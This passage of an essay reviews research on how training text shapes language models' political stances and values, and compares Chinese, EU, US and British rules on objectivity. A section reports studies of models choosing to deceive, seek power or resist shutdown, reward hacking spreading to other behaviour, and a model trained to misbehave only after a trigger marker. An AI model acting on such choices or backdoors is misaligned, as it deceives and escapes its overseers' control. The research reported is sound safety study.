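The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. The team gave four models 4,941 prompts about these countries, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its national language tended to favour its government compared with the English answers. This is only a correlation, and countries that control the press differ from others in many ways.

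Waight and colleagues concede that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on training data best explains them all. Their conclusion is reasonable about the direction of the effect. But only the Llama 2 experiment changed the training text, so nobody knows how much of the difference between Chinese and English answers comes from state media. The commercial models in the paper are now old, but on a companion website Waight and colleagues repeat the memorisation test, the language audit and the comparison of countries with models that were current when the paper appeared.

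### Training on stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied another kind of value: whether a model chooses to deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down. Researchers call such choices misaligned. The web contains plenty of films, novels and research papers in which AI systems make them, and a model answering as an AI assistant might imitate the AI systems it learned about.

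Researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model used an ordinary corpus. For another, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI, which was 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. The other two used the ordinary corpus plus documents written by language models, which made up about 1 percent of the text. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

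The test had 4,174 questions with two answers each. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' specification or its own values. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before post-training.

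| Corpus | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding positive text helped about twice as much, and doing both worked about as well as adding positive text alone. A developer who wants this kind of good behaviour may therefore not need to remove anyone's writing. Adding documents to influence a model is still interference, but it damages the record less than a blocklist that deletes almost a tenth of the corpus.

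All four models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned answer 34 percent of the time, and the model with positive text 9 percent. The gap between them shrank from 36 percentage points to 25, so roughly 70 percent of it remained. The comparison is loose because the prompts before and after post-training were different.

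The model trained on stories about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier for post-training to target. They also found that positive documents could be added late. When these documents appeared only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training, the final misalignment rate was 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when they appeared throughout. Average scores on tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 points.

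The post-training was a fairly mild test, because its safety examples dealt mainly with users who ask for dangerous or abusive content, while the questions dealt with deception and power-seeking by the model. The team also trained each model only once. The questions were multiple-choice, and choosing the right option is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) offers some evidence for the last point. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, can lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. The researchers tried to prevent this spread by training a model on documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with being well aligned. The model stated this belief and kept to it in debates, but the bad behaviour still spread. Tice and colleagues' positive documents also failed to prevent a similar spread.

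### Reward models and the models they are built on

Post-training can itself depend on the corpus. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. They make one by training an existing language model on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores still reflect the original language model.

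Researchers gave ten leading reward models 54 prompts, half about good things and half about bad ones. One prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in a single word. The researchers then ranked the scores that the models gave to words about *agency*, meaning the pursuit of individual goals, and *communion*, meaning relationships with others. On the positive prompts, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words such as "success" higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "friends" higher. Two of the reward models were made by the same developer with the same preference data, but when scoring answers for the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to forms of "Love" and the one built on Llama to forms of "Freedom".

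Before any post-training, Gemma and Llama showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both, using identical settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a method that preserves more of the original model.

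The mathematics of post-training shows why this matters. When developers train a chatbot with a reward model, the result approximates this formula:

p_new(y | x) = p_base(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z

Here x is the question, y is an answer, r is the reward, β sets how strongly training follows the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The pretrained model appears directly as p_base, and it also influences the result indirectly through r if the reward model has inherited its preferences.

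Suppose a pretrained model defends the landlord in the 1970s rent strike with a probability of 70 percent and the tenants with a probability of 30 percent. If the reward model scores both answers equally, post-training leaves these figures unchanged. To make them equal, the reward model has to score the tenants' side higher by this amount:

ln(0.7 / 0.3) / β ≈ 0.85 / β

If it favours the landlord by the same amount instead, the probability of defending him rises to 84 percent.

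The study traces the preferences to the pretrained models but not to particular documents. Llama and Gemma differ in design and training methods as well as corpora, and the study did not vary the training text in a controlled way. The tests also used mainly single words, and a preference for a word such as "freedom" reveals little about political views.

### How quickly post-training changes a stance

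Other experiments suggest that post-training has more influence. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics at intervals during post-training and used GPT-4o to label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. Its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was near its peak after 9 percent of the training.

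When Bhatia and colleagues trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutral answers hardly increased and supportive ones rose by 15 points. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the example dialogues must have caused the difference. They think WildChat made models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides.

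Training on preference pairs usually changed the models' stances less, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets tend to take the same side. Even so, one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Preference training could also change stances substantially when the researchers made pairs that clearly differed in stance.

Results differ on yes-or-no questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions on yes-or-no policy questions. Post-training changed most of the bias scores by a small or moderate amount but reversed a few, including the stay-at-home parenting score for two sizes of Llama 3.1. A model may learn to discuss immigration neutrally and still lean the same way as before when it has to answer yes or no.

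*The Neutral Mask* compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training to show what post-training may leave in place. Before post-training, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but continued a sentence about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege". It seems to have written whatever was likely to follow each phrase on the web, so it had no single political position for post-training to erase. The post-trained version described Medicare for All and summarised the arguments about abortion.

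The paper also measured activity inside the model along a direction that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. Across 84 prompts, the range of scores shrank from 1.75 before post-training to 0.40 afterwards. But researchers could still make the post-trained model's text more partisan by increasing activity along that direction. They had found the direction in the post-trained model, which makes the scores from before post-training harder to interpret.

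Some traits seem to form mainly in post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed open models through training to see when they acquired their pattern of sycophancy, a tendency to give in to the user's opinion. Knowing how a model reacted to pressure from users during pretraining let the researchers explain at most 14 percentage points more of the variation in the final pattern. That contribution grew only once post-training began.

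Later training can also erase a value that a model learned from documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked concern for animals with good results. The model scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers did, which makes the comparison uneven but the rapid loss more striking.

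The text itself may leave a more durable trace. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared versions of a model that had or had not seen certain documents. About nine tenths of the measurable difference remained after full post-training. This difference was evidence of exposure to the documents, and a model could retain that kind of memory without keeping any attitude the documents expressed.

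### Toxic text and its removal

Toxicity is the clearest case in which a cleaner corpus did not lead to a cleaner finished model. The older evidence comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, for which researchers trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. Toxicity filters made the models worse at recognising toxic text, which was a known effect. Quality filters did the same but, more surprisingly, also made the models write more toxic text. The researchers could not predict a filter's effects from the characteristics of the text, which is a good reason for builders to test filters by training models.

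*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* also tested models whose pretraining corpus and test data came from different years. Performance fell, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) did not make up for it. The models were small by current standards, but the result is an early sign that later training cannot always repair a poor choice of pretraining text.

In their experiments with text from the forum 4chan, Li and colleagues also tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. The table compares a model trained only on C4 with one whose corpus was 10 percent 4chan. The scores measure the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100.

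| Treatment | C4 only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example dialogues | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text started out more toxic than the model trained without it, but was less toxic after every treatment. The difference was smallest for example dialogues and largest for steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it generates text. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger for the model trained with 4chan text.

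Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It represents each one as a direction in its internal activity, and it has more concepts than it has room for separate directions. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of two concepts, each with length 1. If the entanglement is close to 1, changing one concept also changes another. In a tiny test model, giving a rare concept more training data reduced its entanglement. A model trained on plenty of abusive text may therefore store toxicity more separately, letting researchers suppress it with little effect on other concepts.

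The benefit had a limit. With 20 percent of the text from 4chan, preference training left a score of 29.3, slightly worse than at 10 percent. It is also unclear whether political slant works the same way. Researchers could treat toxicity because they had examples people labelled as toxic or harmless. To treat a slant towards landlords, they would first need people to agree on which pages are slanted.

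### Training a model to treat both sides alike

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to correct political slant directly. They looked for unequal treatment in pairs of matching requests. For instance, GPT-5.5 wrote a long criticism of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a more qualified critique instead. One of their scores measures whether a model's tone and framing are the same for both sides. Another measures how helpful the model is across all the requests, so a model that hedged on everything could score well on even treatment but badly on helpfulness.

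They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on roughly 1,000 prompts. For prompts about tone, the reward was a product:

reward = (balance of the answer) × (helpfulness of the answer)

Because the reward multiplies balance by helpfulness, a balanced answer that helps nobody earns no reward. The score for even tone rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and the score for helpfulness rose from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models tested, scored 47.4 percent for even tone and 87.6 percent for helpfulness. On another group's test of even-handedness, Qwen3-14B improved from 82 to 98 percent.

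A modest amount of post-training can therefore greatly reduce one kind of political slant, whatever was in the corpus, but it still needs a reference point for balance. Phan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, then give the highest score to answers midway between them. If Gemini wrote a more extreme answer for one side, the midpoint would shift towards that side, and the trained model would learn the shifted midpoint as neutral. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily what most people think.

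The test topics are mostly American, and each test is a single question and answer. Equal treatment also requires the model to know something about each side. If the corpus contained forty accounts of the rent strike by landlords and none by tenants, consistency training could teach the model to be equally polite and thorough about both sides, but not why the tenants stopped paying, unless someone added that information to the training examples.

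### From small experiments to current models

In these experiments, the corpus clearly changed models' favourability towards the Chinese government, their choices about how an AI should behave, and their toxicity. The effect on choices about AI behaviour was by far the largest of those measured in percentage points, and most of it survived post-training. The evidence that pretraining text affects left-right political leaning is weaker. Post-training readily changed how models discussed political issues, but none of these experiments varied the political balance of a whole pretraining corpus.

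The corpus may have a more lasting influence on subjects that get little attention in post-training. This would fit the results on AI behaviour, where the post-training mostly concerned other risks, and the Llama 2 experiment, where the later examples were general instructions in English. But it doesn't explain why unrelated instructions erased the concern for animals. The animal experiment used far fewer documents than Tice and colleagues did, and a value taught by so little text may be easier to lose.

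Larger models may not be less affected. Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma models over "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with size, up to 70 billion parameters. In the Chinese and English audits, the larger Claude model also showed a bigger difference than the smaller one. Neither result comes from an experiment on training text, so both are only suggestive.

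The best controlled experiment on a whole corpus used models with 6.9 billion parameters. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that earlier work had not tested whether such effects hold in leading models, survive their training in reasoning, or influence behaviour in realistic tasks. It describes preliminary experiments with the method on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. Edward James Young reports training Nemotron, an open model with 120 billion parameters, on synthetic documents describing AI systems that misbehaved only after a special marker. The training largely confined the model's misbehaviour to cases where the marker appeared. Large models can therefore learn from such documents too, but both projects added them after pretraining, and neither compared whole corpora.

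It is also unclear whether the effect on a model depends on the number of documents or on their share of the corpus. If it depends on the share, reaching 1 percent of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take 59 billion tokens, almost twelve times what Tice and colleagues added in pretraining. If a fixed number is enough, a government or company could influence a model trained on a very large corpus with relatively few pages.

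A full-scale test is unlikely soon because it would take so much compute. Tice and colleagues used about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train each of their models, by the usual estimate. The largest current training runs use roughly 22,000 times as many, and a controlled comparison needs at least two such runs.

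## Whether the legal demands can be met

Legislators have regulated training data without waiting for experiments on that scale. A demand for objectivity can fail because a developer may be unable to comply, a regulator may be unable to check compliance, or another duty in the same law may forbid what the demand requires. Demands for the four senses of objectivity do not all fail for the same reasons.

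### Four senses under three sets of rules

A developer could come close to non-interference by training on a raw web crawl, and a regulator could check this by looking for filters in the developer's code. Chinese providers don't have that option, because the national standard requires them to filter all their data. Makers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act don't have it either, because they must correct harmful biases in their data. The US order on federal purchases concerns a model's answers, so a vendor could train on unfiltered text, though it would probably need more computing power to get a model as good as one trained on filtered text.

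Standards that don't depend on personal judgment are easier to meet. A regulator can reapply a rule about word counts to a sample and should get the same result. Rules about quality or discrimination are harder to check because competent readers may disagree about which pages break them.

A developer needs a reference to judge whether a corpus is balanced, and only the EU supplies one, namely the people and setting a system is meant for. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a company which builds its own model into a system and offers it directly has the duties for both models and systems. Such a company selling a hiring tool would have good reason to ask whether its pretraining text represents the people who apply for jobs.

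Providers everywhere can follow an accountable procedure, at some cost, but the laws differ on whom they must account to. Under the Chinese central government's Interim Measures, inspectors who learn how a provider chose its data must keep trade secrets confidential. Providers must also answer complaints from the public within time limits they announce. But Zou and Zhang point out that the Measures describe no way for users to appeal when a provider wrongly restricts their access.

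| Sense | Could a developer comply? | Could a regulator check? | Do China's other duties allow it? | Do the EU's, for high-risk systems? | Do the US government's, for vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Roughly, with a raw crawl | Yes, by looking for filters | No, providers must filter everything | No, providers must correct harmful biases | Yes |
| Impersonal standards | Yes for form, partly for quality | Yes, by rerunning filters and comparing readers' judgments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
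| Balance | Only with a stated reference | Only with a reference and reliable labels | Only where political values permit more than one view | Yes, and the intended use supplies the reference | Probably, though choosing pages by their politics could look like encoding a judgment |
| Accountable procedure | Yes, at some cost | Yes, from records made at the time | Yes, mainly towards officials | Yes, mainly towards officials | Yes, and vendors can use disclosure to comply |

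The EU's rule is the most coherent of the three, largely because it requires less and covers only systems with a definite purpose.

### Objectivity within socialist values

Critics object that China's Measures require a provider to increase the objectivity of its data while also upholding the Core Socialist Values and keeping out content that harms the nation's image. Suppose a provider has 100 pages about a disputed government policy, of which 70 support it and 30 criticise it. If its filters remove 27 of the critical pages for breaking the content rules, the critical share falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent (3 of 73 pages). If objectivity is measured by balance, following the content rules has made the corpus less objective, even though the same Measures require the provider to make it more objective.

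The reply to this charge rests on a change in the wording. The April 2023 draft told providers to "ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of the data", as quoted by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. The final text requires "effective measures" to increase these qualities. The law firm Slaughter and May's commentary *Full steam ahead* (2023) describes this as a move from prescribing outcomes to setting a standard for the process. The regulator had reason to give way, because putting security first had openly conflicted with China's ambitions for innovation, according to MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI*.

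On this reading, the law sets a duty of effort and degree:

increase O(C), while keeping C within A

A provider can try to make its corpus as objective as possible, by some chosen measure, while obeying the other rules. These demands don't contradict each other, just as a driver can be told to make good time and obey the speed limit. A provider whose housing data came mostly from landlords could add tenants' accounts. It could also remove repeated copies of the scripted state news that Waight and colleagues found across the Chinese web, since Article 4 doesn't require anyone to train on every copy.

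The reply fails on subjects where A permits only one view. Every lawful corpus then has an effective number of views of one, which the provider cannot increase. The text also gives no baseline for comparison. The provider in the example has reduced objectivity relative to the raw crawl, but it may still improve on the first lawful version of its corpus.

"Effective measures" may also be a stricter requirement than it looks. *A Red Flag?* (2023), by Abiri and Huang, two law professors working in China, explains that Chinese law often judges effectiveness by results. Its example is the noise pollution law, which requires "effective measures" from anyone who makes noise. It also notes that the Measures contain no exemption for a provider that took enough care. Unlike noise, however, objectivity has no agreed unit of measurement. An official who wanted results would have to rely on forbidden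 content, which the national standard does count, and a cautious provider would then delete more.

Chinese scholars saw some of these problems in the draft. Abiri and Huang report that Xu Ke, a law professor in Beijing, objected that training data does not map directly to what a model generates. Wang Liming, who helped draft China's civil code, wanted reduced liability for flaws that are unavoidable with current technology, as in medical liability. Such a rule would suit a demand for objectivity well, because it would excuse a provider that had done what was feasible.

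An official could instead deny that any conflict exists by arguing that socialist values are correct, so text opposing them is not objective. Article 7(4) would then add little to Article 4, and this use of "objective" matches none of the four senses. ChinaTalk attributes a more cynical reading to the writer Kevin Xu, that "diversity" may be purposefully vague. If the demand has no definite content, it can't contradict anything, but nobody can know whether they have complied with it.

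A provider can therefore meet both duties for most of a corpus, but not for criticism of the government, where readers have the most reason to want a selection that does not take the government's side.

### A neutrality rule that names an ideology

The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* forbids developers from intentionally encoding ideological judgments. It also calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies. Its description of DEI includes the distortion of facts about race or sex, which almost anyone would consider a fault in a model. But it also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which scholars use and debate.

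Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told the Washington Post that the order is not itself neutral, because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. David Sacks, who helped design the order, did little to counter this criticism. Asked about ideological bias, he told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

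Whether a vendor can satisfy both principles depends on what "incorporation" means. Suppose the city's files show that the landlord in the 1970s rent strike charged Black tenants more for the same flats. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to report this if asked. Some historians would attribute the higher rents to systemic racism and others to one man's greed. If the user asks why this happened, a model that describes both explanations seems to satisfy both principles. But if an agency treated any mention of systemic racism as ideology, the vendor would have to choose between a complete answer and the agency's idea of neutrality.

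The order's list of concepts appears in its statement of purpose, but the binding neutrality principle mentions only "ideological dogmas such as DEI". The Office of Management and Budget left out "such as DEI" when it restated the principle for agencies. Vendors therefore work under a more even-handed rule than the president's explanation suggests, though the order remains in force.

Critics doubt that agencies will apply the order even-handedly. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that the wording is vague enough for agency leaders to apply it on a whim, and that companies will feel pressure to adopt the administration's views on subjects such as climate change. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) reasons that because people can always contest what counts as political bias, the order lets the government use federal contracts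 to discipline developers. R Street, a free-market think tank, also raised concerns about government overreach, so the criticism is not confined to the left.

The activist Christopher Rufo, who advised officials on the order, defended it in City Journal. "The choice of values is inevitable," he wrote, since every AI company builds some set of values into its models. He argued that companies remain free to choose theirs and the government is free to buy from someone else. This is reasonable as an argument about purchasing, since a government that expects its civil servants to be nonpartisan can expect the same of software that drafts their letters. But if every model embodies somebody's values, so does the one the government buys, which makes it hard to describe the government's choice as neutral.

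The law professor Alan Rozenshtein took a middle position, judging the order probably constitutional and its principles "normatively reasonable (if imperfectly articulated)" in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025). An earlier paper he co-wrote, *Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models* (Grimmelmann, Reid and Rozenshtein, 2024), seems to conflict with this view. It argued that a general-purpose model has no neutral baseline from which to measure bias. Removing the model's standing instructions doesn't produce one, because the people who trained it had already chosen what data to gather and how to organise it.

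The two positions are compatible, because Grimmelmann and colleagues also think that a specific application can have a baseline. In their example, a history tutor that shows racially diverse Nazi soldiers has failed at history, whatever anyone thinks of diversity. The order similarly criticises a model that changed the race or sex of Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Agencies often buy software for one job, and the budget office's memorandum allows for this by saying that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. But narrow tools seldom have to discuss politics, so the neutrality principle matters most for general chatbots, which have the vaguest baseline.

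### Testing answers instead of the corpus

The US government regulates answers, so it does not have to decide how many left-leaning documents a corpus should contain. Developers can also change answers a good deal in post-training, as Phan and colleagues showed when they made a model's tone more even.

But whoever tests the answers must choose the questions, decide which requests count as a matching pair and say what an equally good reply would be. A set of 1,000 test prompts is also a collection, so all the arguments about selection apply to it. A tester who asked only about landlords' complaints could pass a model that handled tenants' complaints badly. As long as the prompts aren't secret, the problem is smaller than it is for a pretraining corpus, because a critic can read 1,000 prompts in a few days and nobody can read a whole corpus.

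The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, proposed secret tests of AI models in a draft contract clause of June 2026. The government could run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks, and would have to reveal them only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against the contractor, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Secrecy keeps developers from training a model to pass the specific questions, but it also prevents anyone from pointing out a slanted test until the government is already acting against a contractor.

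The June draft also brought the training corpus back into scope by listing the selection of training data among the ways a developer might introduce ideological dogma. An earlier version had required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, but the June draft required them to ensure it. Chinese regulators, by contrast, had made their own draft less strict.

In comments submitted in August, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and three other groups urged the GSA to remove the neutrality provision. They objected that it used terms such as "scientific inquiry" and "objectivity" without explaining how a developer should implement or measure them. Large companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, also complained about the clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The agency issued final language around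 the start of October. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that this language included some changes industry groups had requested and would take effect on 19 October.

Documents are a weaker check than tests. The order lets vendors show that they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt, or standing instructions. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) finds an implicit assumption in the federal framework that inspecting these instructions is enough. The instructions would not reveal a slant learned in pretraining. A vendor could disclose sincere instructions to treat landlords and tenants fairly, while the model still favoured landlords because of its pretraining data.

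The Brennan Center describes how a company anxious to please officials could deliberately train a model on articles that deny climate science. The model's answers would sound objective, and users would be less likely to notice the bias than if the model refused to discuss the subject. Testing the model's outputs might reveal the bias, but only if the tester wanted to find it.

A rule on outputs therefore moves much of the problem from the corpus to the test, and it does not fill gaps in the training data.

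### Due impartiality in British broadcasting

Vagueness alone doesn't make a rule unworkable, though many critics of both governments' rules object to it. Courts apply standards such as "reasonable care" every day. A closer comparison is the Communications Act 2003, which requires British broadcasters to show "due impartiality" in news and in programmes about political controversy and current public policy. The regulator, Ofcom, has had to decide what this means in practice.

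Ofcom's code defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters need not give every view equal time or represent every argument. On major controversies, they must include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give each due weight. A documentary about the rent strike would need to include the landlord's side as well as the tenants', but not a guest who denied that the strike took place.

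When viewers complain, Ofcom can watch the programme, ask the broadcaster to respond and publish a decision with reasons. It considers the subject, the type of programme and what the audience would expect. In 2019 it fined RT, a Russian state-funded channel, £200,000 over seven programmes, most of them about the war in Syria or the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury. RT argued in court that its programmes helped to offset the dominant view in other British media, and that Ofcom should have taken that view into account. The High Court rejected the challenge in 2020, as did the Court of Appeal in 2021.

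The British standard also rests on political values. Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, impartiality does not require detachment from fundamental democratic principles, such as the right to vote and the rule of law. So the demand for objectivity in China's Measures is not absurd just because political values lie behind it. The two standards differ in which views their values exclude. British broadcasters must include opposing views on subjects such as government policy, where Chinese providers have to be most careful about them.

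A corpus lacks much of what makes due impartiality workable. Ofcom judges one programme at a time, on a known subject, and anyone can watch the same programme and disagree. Broadcasters have learned roughly where the limits are from its published decisions. Such guidance is useful because people disagree about what open-ended standards require, as the Llano County judges did. The enforcement that Chinese regulators have publicised has mostly concerned other matters, so providers have had little chance to learn from decisions what "objectivity" requires.

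A regulator with access to the corpus could still borrow the method. It could choose 50 disputed subjects, draw 100 random pages about each, and ask readers whether the significant views appear with due weight. That comes to 5,000 pages, not many more than the 4,000 items people already read under the Chinese standard. The readers would need to know the subjects well, and someone would still have to choose the 50 subjects. But the readers would judge each subject as a whole instead of one item at a time.

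### Approximate neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) reject full neutrality as a goal but think developers can approximate it. They argue on philosophical grounds that a moderate view is itself a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right, and that declining to act favours whichever side is already stronger. They also argue that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and nobody can be sure of another person's intentions. Their technical argument is that people choose the data and rate the answers, and that a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular reply.

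They take the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree from the philosopher Joseph Raz. If they are right, the wording of the legal demands matters a lot. Nobody can fully meet the US order's requirement that models "shall be neutral", and its ban on intentional encoding depends on intentions that outsiders can't fully know. China's Article 7(4) is more realistic on this point because it requires only an increase in objectivity.

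Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques, mainly for a model's answers and the range of models available. Most have some counterpart in building a corpus.

| Technique | For models and their answers | For a training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline the question | Leave out political pages |
| Avoidance | Give related facts without answering | No clear counterpart |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present all reasonable views | Include pages supporting each reasonable view |
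| Output transparency | Label a slanted answer | Label each document's source and slant |
| Uniform neutrality | Treat different users and matching topics alike | Use filters that wrongly remove each group's pages equally often |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirror each user's own leaning | Impractical, since each user would need a separate corpus |
| System transparency | Publish the model's known biases and their sources | Publish the contents, rules and measured leanings |
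| Neutrality through diversity | Offer models with different leanings | Train different models on different corpora |

Removing a topic from a corpus works much worse than refusing to answer a question about it. If a chatbot declines a question about rent strikes, the user can see that it declined and look elsewhere. If a builder removes every page about rent strikes from the corpus, the user sees only a vague or mistaken reply.

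Reasonable pluralism may work better in some ways for a corpus than for a model's answers. Fisher and colleagues worry that answers presenting every view will be long and tiring to read, but a model can train on any number of accounts without burdening a reader. Their other worry, that somebody must decide which views are reasonable, applies equally to a corpus.

Tests suggest that developers can get models to present several views. On 3,000 prompts asking for political opinions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, presented several views 99.3 percent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about a fifth of its answers. These figures are rough because GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and its labels matched those of human checkers only 75 percent of the time.

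For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions and might list its training data as a source of bias. Different countries would need different labels. The labels would tell users more than the summaries that California and the EU require, because they would include measurements. Fisher and colleagues leave open who should decide what goes on them.

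Their last technique leaves each model with a bias and relies on users to compare several. RT made a similar argument about television, and the British courts did not accept it as an excuse for a single broadcaster. A further obstacle for corpora is that the large datasets Ceron and colleagues compared already had very similar political stances. A government that wanted this kind of diversity would have to encourage builders to collect different text from one another, whereas Article 7(4) calls for each provider to make its own data more diverse. If every provider added the same sources, each corpus would improve, but the choice between them would stay as narrow as before.
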